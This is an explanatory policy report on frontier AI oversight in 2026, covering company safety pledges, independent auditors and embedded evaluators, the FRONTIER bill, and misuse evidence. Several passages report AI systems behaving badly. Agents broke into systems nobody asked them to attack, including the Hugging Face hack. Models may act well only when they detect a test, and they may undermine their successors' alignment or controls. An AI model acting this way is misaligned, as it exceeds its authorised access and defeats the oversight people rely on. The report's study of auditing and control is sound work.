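Companies have been worse at keeping promises that demand more of them. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling AI more intelligent than people. It disbanded the research team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that share. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its safety framework to let it relax some requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change publicly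 and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its policy and dropped the original version's unilateral commitment to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that such promises made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic did add a commitment to publish regular risk reports.

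### Resignations and the race

Some critics of the frontier AI companies have worked on their systems. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) reports that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company by early October and called its culture "broken". On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged other safety-minded staff to leave in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026).

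Robinson's departure is awkward for self-governance because so much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's models comes from the reports he oversaw. Duball also recounts a New York Times report on emails in which OpenAI staff raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face hack. Executives wanted faster testing, and the proper security checks did not happen. Staff had the knowledge that supposedly makes companies the best overseers, but they could not get the company to act on it. Gadinis likewise considers monitoring the weak point, because in corporate scandals from Enron to FTX, insiders knew about the problems well before outsiders did.

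If the most worried employees follow Bengio's advice and leave, the companies may lose the people most likely to object to an unsafe release. Anthropic was founded on the opposite theory, that it is better to have cautious developers at the frontier than to leave it to others.

Competition is a problem for that theory. Suppose two developers find the same dangerous flaw in their new models, and fixing it would take three months. If both delay release, neither falls behind, but if only one does, the other can win its customers and spend the revenue on its next model. Anthropic's founders wrote in their letter to investors that withholding their most capable model had meant "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that reducing the harm requires legal liability, regulation and a change to the race. Voluntary standards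 can help if every company keeps them, but the accord includes no way of dealing with a company that doesn't.

The companies reject much of this. OpenAI replied to Robinson that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. September's halted rollout is at least one example of slowing down. Huang said after the White House meeting that innovation and safety do not conflict. Zuckerberg presented the accord as only a start.

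Some of the companies want the government to go further. On 2 June OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework that would write recent and pending state laws into national law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, and Altman and Brockman renewed the call for standards late in the year. Anthropic has also asked Congress for a law. A company that expects to behave carefully anyway has good commercial reasons to want its rivals bound by the same rules, but asking for them may hurt it politically. *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) reported that in September, as calls for regulation grew, Trump resisted a slowdown and lashed out at Anthropic.

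## The case for independent auditors and evaluators

Insiders can raise concerns about a model and be overruled without the public hearing of it. Supporters of independent auditing want the models checked by outsiders who have the skill to understand them and no stake in selling them. Almost nobody in the dispute rejects this outright. The White House accord asks companies to hire an auditor by the end of December, and Illinois will require one from 2028. People disagree about who should choose the auditors, what the auditors should be allowed to see, and who should have to act on what they find.

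### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield, a law professor and economist at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, develop the fullest theory of the idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They begin by arguing that governments lack the technical skill to turn a goal such as "safe" into a test that an engineer could run, and that leaving the tests to industry hands political choices about acceptable risk to people whom voters cannot remove.

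One proposed remedy is a market in regulation. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Every company in the industry must hire one of these regulators, but can choose which one and can switch. The regulators compete on price and convenience, and since all must reach the same outcome, in theory none can win customers by being lax. The government audits the results and suspends or revokes the licence of a regulator whose clients do badly. An early version of the proposal, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), explains that this differs from self-regulation because the government, not the regulated company, sets the outcome.

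For frontier models, Hadfield and Clark use the example of biological weapons. A licensing agency of experts would accept only testing firms whose work "warrants high confidence" that a model does not help terrorists make dangerous toxins. The experts would decide what counts as high confidence and replace that standard with firmer measures as the science improved. Developers would pay the testers' fees, which might draw investors and engineers into a field that governments struggle to staff.

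This scheme would be difficult to apply to frontier AI, for reasons that Hadfield and Clark partly acknowledge. They hope that a government could supervise five or ten private regulators instead of a thousand companies. But the country has only about five frontier laboratories, so the government might supervise more regulators than developers. Hadfield and Clark do warn that if an industry has only two or three companies, private regulators will not have enough customers to compete.

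Measuring the outcome is harder still. A city can count car crashes and trace them to the regulator that approved the cars. But the government can't score a verifier by counting catastrophes when the aim is to have none, and ten years without one might mean that the verifier's methods were good or that it was lucky. The government would have to judge the methods themselves, which would take much of the expertise it had hoped to get from verifiers.

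### From theory to bills

California legislators considered a version of the scheme in 2025. Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would have let the state approve private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, with a defence against some lawsuits over injury and property damage as an incentive. The legislature instead passed SB 53 that year, which did not require outside audits.

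SB 813's liability shield was its weak point. Developers would have had the most reason to seek a certificate for a model that was likely to hurt someone, and a victim would have had to overcome the judgement of a certifier the developer had chosen.

Fathom, the non-profit whose chief executive argued for competing private verifiers, supported SB 813 before it backed FRONTIER. Fathom likes the federal bill because it sets one public standard and would let the government revoke a verifier's licence if its work failed in practice. Unlike SB 813, FRONTIER makes verification compulsory for the largest developers.

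The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, studies how to audit frontier companies but does not sell audits. It has proposed a scale of assurance levels, from a short audit that relies heavily on what the company chooses to provide to continuous verification that should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Stating the level in an audit report would help readers, because "independently audited" could describe either end of the scale. In a statement included in *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, AVERI called FRONTIER the strongest federal proposal to date, but wanted its auditing provisions clarified and state laws kept until their federal replacements were ready.

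### Compliance, adequacy and testing

Suppose a developer commits in its safety framework to asking the model 200 questions about making pathogens before each release, and to adding safeguards if the model answers more than 20 well. A compliance auditor would check that staff asked all 200 questions, scored the answers honestly and added safeguards if the score was above 20. An accounting firm with some technical help could probably do this.

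Someone assessing adequacy would ask whether 200 questions are enough, whether 20 is a sensible limit, and whether the safeguards work. Answering these questions requires knowledge of biology and of how models behave, and two competent assessors might disagree. An evaluator who tests the model directly would write new questions, perhaps after retraining the model not to refuse, and could find an ability that the developer's questions did not reveal.

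A company can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, it might have a good framework but a model that behaves well only when it detects a test. The Illinois audits will cover only compliance. FRONTIER would also cover adequacy for the very largest developers, but it would let assessors decide how much of their own testing they need to do.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, already combines these jobs. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would act against their developers' intentions. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated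 R&D" section*, a separate check of Anthropic's claims, drew on five passages that the company had removed from the public version of its risk report, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

No law required this, and it gave outsiders a comparison of four rival companies that none of them could have produced alone. But it covered only companies that agreed to take part, which did not include xAI.

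### How FRONTIER would license verifiers

Under the July U.S. House text of FRONTIER, an applicant for a licence as an independent verification organization (IVO) would submit a plan to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan would describe the applicant's tests and methods, how it would keep them up to date, how it would prescribe corrections and follow up on them, and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary could license the applicant only after finding it independent of the AI industry and every element of its plan adequate. Expert panels on particular dangers could advise on licences, much as Hadfield and Clark suggested.

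The developer would have to give its IVO timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems. It could impose reasonable security and confidentiality rules, but only narrow ones that protect trade secrets and business information, and the IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access in its report. The IVO would send each report to the government and the developer at the same moment, so the developer could not negotiate the wording first. From there the timetable is tight:

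| Time limit | What must happen |
|---|---|
| 14 days after the developer gets the report | The developer tells the IVO in writing how it will carry out the recommended corrections |
| 7 days after that reply | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether the corrections are adequate |
| 30 days after the developer gets the report | The developer sends the government the key findings and the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report |
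| 7 days after new information undermines an earlier finding | The IVO sends a supplementary report |
| 72 hours after finding an imminent catastrophic risk | The IVO refers the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who may issue an emergency order |

An IVO would lose its licence if the Under Secretary found that models it had verified were not adequately protected, unless the IVO had identified the weakness, recommended a sufficient correction and been ignored. This would give IVOs good reason to report weaknesses in writing.

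The standard it would apply is much less precise. FRONTIER counts protections as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Suppose a model should bring $50 billion in benefits and might cause a disaster costing $10 trillion. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is $10 billion and the model passes. At 1 in 100, it is $100 billion and the model fails. No existing test can reliably distinguish those two probabilities, so a private assessor would be making the kind of political judgement that Hadfield and Clark wanted to keep with the government. The Under Secretary would approve the assessor's method, which helps, but the bill does not specify how many deaths a given benefit is worth.

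The Government Accountability Office's yearly report on the IVOs' independence would also cover how many had licences, whether they could meet demand and what kept new ones out. The office would make recommendations but would have no power to change a licence.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators often saw a model only shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late to catch some of the worst problems. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out that the Hugging Face hack arose much earlier in development, so a test of the finished product could not have caught it. A misaligned model might also cause damage while the company was still using it internally, for instance by corrupting the training of its successor. Much of the risk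 also depends on the company's procedures, and nobody can learn by questioning a model whether, for example, the company monitors every copy of it.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised the same. Anthropic acted first, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. One reason it gave was that publishing some safety evidence would help attackers or competitors, so the company would show that evidence to evaluators and let them publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now have company equipment and workspace.

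Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) describes more of the terms. The METR team has roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment staff, and Anthropic encourages employees to talk to METR as they would to colleagues. Anthropic cannot veto a report, but it can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

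OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes a pilot with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Its protocols also cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes. Two of the assessors have published their terms, which show that their work is narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

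| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls | Whether OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks |
| Access | Similar to that of internal risk staff | Limited to an agreed scope, across training, testing and internal use | On-site review of internal alignment tests |
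| Publication | No veto; redactions in fixed categories, on which METR may comment | Public reports; Apollo may explain the conditions and limits of its work | Independent findings for OpenAI and the public |

Apollo Research sets out its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which calls the right to explain its limits an essential part of the deal. Without that right, readers might take "found no problem" to mean "looked everywhere". Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, describes its narrower task in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Studying OpenAI's tests could be more useful than running another test on one model, because the company will use the same tests on future models.

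NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI for its choice of assessors and for acting without being forced to. But he noted that OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. Six weeks is a reasonable length for a trial but would be a poor permanent arrangement for a company whose models change every few months.

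### How independent are the evaluators?

The least charitable view of these arrangements was published before they were made. In September, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not, because METR lacked independence, staff and any authority that Anthropic could not take back. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

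Some conflicts of interest are unavoidable for now, because most people who know how to test a frontier model learned by working at frontier companies or alongside those who did. A rule that excluded them all would leave independent auditors who were easy to fool. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reported. Requiring disclosure and cooling-off periods, and barring auditors from assessing their friends, is more practical than accepting only people with no ties to the industry.

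Financial ties between evaluators and AI companies are easier to regulate than personal ones. METR relies on donations and says it does not accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has taken free model access and computing credits. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet its evaluators also include Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses adopt Claude under a partnership with Anthropic. Goodfire, one of OpenAI's assessors, is a venture-backed company in which Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, invested in 2025. A licensing agency should ask about both ties before anyone relies on the results, though neither shows that an assessment will be biased.

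### When the client chooses and pays

Under the Illinois law, developers will choose and pay their auditors. Bullock expects this to cause a race to the bottom, in which auditors compete to give their customers the least trouble. He argues that eventually little except an uncertain risk of lawsuits would discourage a developer from hiring a firm that approves everything.

An example with invented numbers shows why that risk may not be enough. An auditor makes a profit of $3 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years, for a total of $15 million. During an audit, it finds a serious weakness. If it reports this bluntly, there is a 40% chance that the developer will hire someone else, an expected loss of $6 million. If it softens the report, there is a 1% chance that the weakness leads to a disaster for which a court makes the auditor pay $100 million, an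 expected loss of $1 million. The auditor's expected loss is therefore $5 million higher if it reports honestly, and the chance of being held liable would have to rise from 1% to 6% to make the two losses equal.

FRONTIER would remove most of the liability. A licensed IVO would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless someone seriously hurt, or the family of someone killed or seriously hurt, could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that followed the act and its rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. The immunity has a purpose, because few firms would assess models if one mistake could bankrupt them. But nearly all of an IVO's incentive to be careful would then come from the fear of losing its licence.

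In the example, an auditor with three similar clients would lose $45 million if it lost its licence. Softening the report would be the worse choice if the chance of losing the licence were above about 13%. An auditor with one client would lose only $15 million, so the chance would have to be above 40%. In an industry with about five developers, many verifiers would have only one or two clients, so the threat of losing a licence, which FRONTIER relies on, would be at its weakest.

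The bill forbids large developers from making payment for a compliance audit depend on the result. It contains no such ban for IVO assessments and leaves their conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's rules. Even a strict ban would not address the main problem, which is that a developer can pay this year's fee in full and then not renew the contract if it dislikes the result.

### The Gujarat experiment

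An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a more thorough remedy. The state required many industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Between 2009 and 2011, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator to change this system for about half of a group of 473 plants, selected at random.

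The researchers randomly assigned auditors to those plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Other inspectors revisited some of the plants to repeat the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many reported readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants then cut their pollution. The same audit firms often worked under both systems, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the honesty of particular firms.

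The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat measurements. Anyone with the right instrument could remeasure a chimney's emissions, but a second assessor of an AI company's safeguards might reach a different answer for honest reasons.

### Which remedies would carry over

Central payment would be the simplest part to copy. New York and Illinois already plan to charge large developers for the cost of state oversight, and Congress could collect a similar fee and use it to pay verifiers. If the developer in the invented example could neither hire nor dismiss the verifier, the verifier would lose nothing by being blunt, and even a small chance of losing its licence would give it a reason to report honestly.

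Random assignment is more awkward with so few firms. Testing for biological weapons and testing for deception take different skills, and a draw might send the wrong specialists. The agency could instead draw from a short list of qualified verifiers and rotate them every few years. But a new team needs months to learn how a company's systems work, and each rotation exposes the company's secrets to more people. Some overlap between the old and new teams would reduce the delay. Developers would largely lose the ability to choose among verifiers, which is what makes Hadfield and Clark's scheme a market. That loss would be acceptable in a market with five customers, although verifiers would then need some other reason to improve their methods, such as paid research contracts.

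The July bill would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate an earlier one, but the same IVO might carry out both. Sending a different team, without warning, to recheck a random sample of findings would be closer to what worked in Gujarat. Government testers could do some of this too. The SAFE AI Act's government evaluators would avoid the commercial conflict altogether, but they would rely on CAISI's small staff.

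### Auditors as the main overseer

Hadfield and Clark would let private regulators, with the government's permission, impose requirements on their clients and collect fines. The American proposals would grant much less power. An IVO under FRONTIER could recommend and report but could not issue orders. American courts also limit how far Congress can give binding authority to private bodies, which generally need a government agency supervising them.

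Evaluators who work by agreement have even less power. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place inside big banks. METR has similar access but less authority, because a bank cannot remove its examiners and their agency can punish the bank. METR's power comes from publishing, which has some force now that Anthropic has public shareholders who would want to know why an evaluator had been asked to leave.

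Hadfield and Clark give two examples of what can go wrong when government oversight of private checking is weak. Credit rating agencies, which had no formal oversight and were protected from liability for their errors, approved the securities behind the 2008 financial crisis. The Federal Aviation Administration had too little money to supervise Boeing properly and relied on the company to certify much of its own work on the 737 MAX. FRONTIER would at least supervise its verifiers, but it would give them similar protection from lawsuits, and the July text authorised no money for the agency that would license them.

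These are reasons to give auditors a large share of the checking, but not primary oversight. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment supported the July bill because outside evaluation could quickly build capacity "beyond exec branch scrambles" and show what happens inside the companies. A regulator with its own evidence could have asked Anthropic to fix Fable 5 before the launch, without relying on a call from Amazon. State attorneys general who signed up under FRONTIER would also receive the IVOs' reports and referrals, so a Commerce Secretary who ignored a warning could not keep it within the department. The attorneys general could sue a developer that hid records from its IVO or misled the government about the findings. If the developer answered every finding on time but fixed nothing, they would have a case only if the Under Secretary's rules had made the corrections compulsory.

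## The view that misuse should come first

An agency or auditor with a small staff has to decide which dangers to examine first. The officials behind the June 2026 executive order chose misuse, and cyberattacks in particular. That spring, according to *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, Vice President JD Vance had told the heads of the largest AI companies that models able to find software flaws on their own could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants. He said local governments were not equipped to handle such attacks.

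### The argument from known attackers

Criminals and foreign intelligence services were breaking into computers long before language models existed, and if a model makes the work cheaper, some of them will use it. People can predict this without a theory of the model's goals, but to judge the risk of losing control of a model, they have to guess how it will behave in situations it has never encountered.

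Some attackers have already misused AI. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cites an espionage campaign, reported by Anthropic in autumn 2025, in which AI did almost all the work. It also cites reports that suspected Chinese operators used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country in August 2026. Booz Allen is a consultancy with an interest in selling cyber defence, so its forecasts deserve some caution, but these examples don't depend on the forecasts.

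Supporters also point to the size of the possible harm. Anthropic estimates that cybercrime costs the world perhaps $500 billion a year, though it admits the figure is hard to determine. A biological attack could be worse, because nobody can take back a virus once it is spreading.

The last argument for putting misuse first is that testing for it is practical. Before a developer releases a model, a tester can put it on a practice network and count how many steps of an attack it completes, without having to know why the model does what it does.

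### What Mythos showed

*Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting it. Anthropic said the model had found nearly all the flaws without human guidance.

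Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its model sound remarkable, so a test by the British government is stronger evidence. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested models on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

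The simulated network had no defenders watching it, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but the institute could not say how the model would do against well-defended ones.

Models' cyber abilities have been growing quickly. In November 2025 the institute estimated that they were doubling every eight months, or growing by a factor of about 2.8 a year. By February it had shortened the estimated doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly a factor of six a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, though the institute did not know whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

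Senator Mark Warner told a hearing in June that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, citing the head of the NSA. An unnamed official gave a milder account in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026). The official said Mythos had found weaknesses in highly secure government systems within hours, but could not necessarily exploit them that quickly.

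The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. If he is right about the other models, misuse is still a concern, because attackers would have good alternatives even if Mythos were restricted.

### How opinion changed in Washington

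Trump revoked President Biden's order on safety testing on the first day of his second term. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that his White House later opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access to Mythos from roughly 50 companies to 120. The newsletter *The Mythos Boomerang* quoted Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, who talked of releasing future models only once they were proven safe, "just like an FDA drug". Susie Wiles publicly softened that message.

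Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) described officials in mid-May as spooked by the new models but divided over what to do. The spy agencies and the Commerce Department also disagreed about who should evaluate models, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). The June order gave the NSA the leading role.

Mythos was probably not the only cause. GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* pointed to voters' growing dislike of AI, and suggested that the White House had softened its tone towards Anthropic because it wanted the model for itself. Still, the timing is hard to explain without Mythos. According to Bullock, the administration had spent months dismissing national security worries about AI, and had engaged with the subject mainly by trying to override state safety laws. Within two months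 of the announcement, it had an order on testing.

### More flaws, and a small share exploited

If AI were already helping attackers on a large scale, there should be more successful attacks. So far the clearest change is in the number of known security flaws. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 flaws recorded in 2026 by 13 November. Another tracker counted 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people using AI to search for flaws. Only 442 of the new entries, less than half a percent, came from Anthropic.

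The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has not risen with the total. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* found first evidence of exploitation for 495 flaws in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number published, down from 1.9% a year earlier. Attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers had discovered with AI tools.

These figures count against the idea that AI has set off a wave of attacks, but the number of exploited flaws still rises if the total doubles and the share exploited stays about the same. If the 1.4% holds for all 100,000 flaws, attackers will use about 1,400 of them, compared with about 900 if the higher 1.9% is applied to 2025's 48,000. Google's researchers, whose count is smaller, also found an increase. They counted 141 flaws disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, according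 to a news report on their findings (Greig, 2026, *Google*).

Attackers have also become faster. The median time between a flaw's publication and its known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. But the number of flaws they exploited within a month of publication stayed at around 200, although they had many more to choose from.

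Google's researchers suspect that attackers use AI more to study published software patches than to discover unknown flaws. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what a patch fixed, then target people who haven't installed it. Releasing many patches therefore helps organisations that update quickly but may temporarily endanger those that don't, such as a rural hospital without security staff.

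These counts don't measure damage. An attacker can shut down a hospital with only one flaw, so the harm could grow greatly even if the share of flaws exploited stayed at 1.4%.

### The biological evidence

Attempts at biological misuse are too rare to study by counting them. The best public evidence comes from an experiment with harmless materials, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, were given 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.

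The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. The developers' filters for dangerous requests were off, so the trial measured what the models could contribute, not how well the safeguards worked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

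Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily have produced. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but that difference fell just short of statistical significance. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have made novices somewhat less likely to succeed or more than twice as likely.

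The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few people finished that, by the researchers' calculation, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of success.

There are further reasons not to apply the result to the models of late 2026. The 2025 models often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology systems have since reduced such errors, and that people are getting better at using AI. They also studied only novices, and a trained biologist would be more likely to spot a model's mistakes and ask better follow-up questions. They warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

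However, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that progress may be slower than written tests imply. YouTube may have been more helpful because laboratory work depends on manual skills that people learn by watching. Better text answers may not teach those skills.

Developers' later assessments of their own models suggest that the danger has grown. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers weapons that already exist. In November the company judged that the newer Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. Crossing a threshold does not show that a novice could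 now succeed in a laboratory. Repeating the trial with current models and more participants would be the best way to find out.

### Why this priority favours the security agencies

If misuse comes first, the NSA's knowledge of attackers and their targets is an overseer's most valuable asset. The White House order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which makes sense if the culprit is a person.

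National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross shares Kupor's view that regulation would quickly become obsolete. In August he called for a "flexible, adaptable structure" in which the government and companies share information and respond quickly to problems, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) reported that the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said later that month that the agency wanted access to "all the models", though he did not show that the testing programme was fully running.

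Access controls fit the same approach, because a developer can give different users different versions of a model. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals, who can apply for models that block fewer requests. The company can check an applicant's employer and stated purpose, but an intelligence agency is more likely to know whether the employer is a front for a foreign government.

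The NSA has a conflict of interest as a tester, however. Defense One cites a New York Times report that the agency is using Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. An agency that spies on foreign networks can benefit when a flaw in widely used software stays open, but hospitals and banks need it fixed. The Treasury and CISA help run Gold Eagle, which should give defenders a say in such cases.

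The argument for secret testing is also weaker than the argument for secret intelligence. Britain's AI Security Institute, a civilian body, published its results on Mythos along with the reasons to be careful with them. In *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026), Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, praised the NSA's expertise but objected to the government reportedly telling CAISI to stop publishing its tests. CAISI had earlier publicly exposed security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which helped American businesses avoid them. Officials who took biological misuse as seriously as cyberattacks would also need experts from outside the NSA.

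### Defenders need the same abilities

Restricting a model like Mythos could leave the public less safe, because Mythos has already helped defenders a good deal. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, 271 of them found by Mythos, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Anthropic reported that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times the usual number of fixes.

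Supporters of prioritizing misuse reply that defenders should get the model first, as the June order intends. That is a good answer in principle, but someone has to decide how many defenders to include. When the White House opposed wider access to Mythos, it reduced the chance of theft or a leak but left about 70 companies without the model.

A head start is only useful if people repair the flaws they find. Schneier wrote in June that almost none of the flaws in Anthropic's report had been patched. Five months into the programme, VulnCheck called AI tools incredibly valuable for discovering flaws but found that Anthropic's published figures did not reconcile. Funding the volunteers who maintain much of the world's software might now do more good than reviewing each new model for longer.

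### Models that anyone can download

Access controls and the government's testing framework don't cover open-weight models, yet the administration wants more of them. Cairncross said in August that he wanted the whole planet to prefer American open-source AI. Meanwhile, the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot kept releasing more capable open models. *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reports that cheaper models in general have become much better at hacking. Attackers may therefore not need frontier models.

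The best reply is that a delay still helps. If the strongest closed models are six months ahead of the open ones, defenders have six months to fix the weaknesses the closed models reveal before everyone has the same ability. This works for software because its owners can repair it, but much less well for biology, where six months would rarely be enough to develop a vaccine and give it to a whole population. The government can also test open models without anyone's permission, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's, but only after release.

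### Harm that no user intended

Even a good test of hacking ability shows only what a model can do when someone tells it to attack. In the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI's agents broke into a company that nobody had asked them to attack. A cyber benchmark also wouldn't detect a chatbot that encourages a lonely teenager to hurt himself, because that takes no technical skill.

Those who put misuse first can answer that ability tests cover part of the control problem, since a model too weak to break out of a secure network for a criminal is also too weak to do it unprompted. But the tests offer less reassurance as models improve, and eventually none. Constantin (2026) reported in July, in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, that frontier models were becoming too capable for the hacking benchmarks. Once every leading model passes, the results no longer distinguish models that stay within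 their instructions from those that don't.

A small agency could still reasonably begin with the abilities it knows how to measure and add other tests later.

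## The view that loss of control should come first

People who put loss of control first worry that models could attack without being told to. They gained real cases to cite between July and September 2026, when four American companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems during tests.

### The argument in four steps

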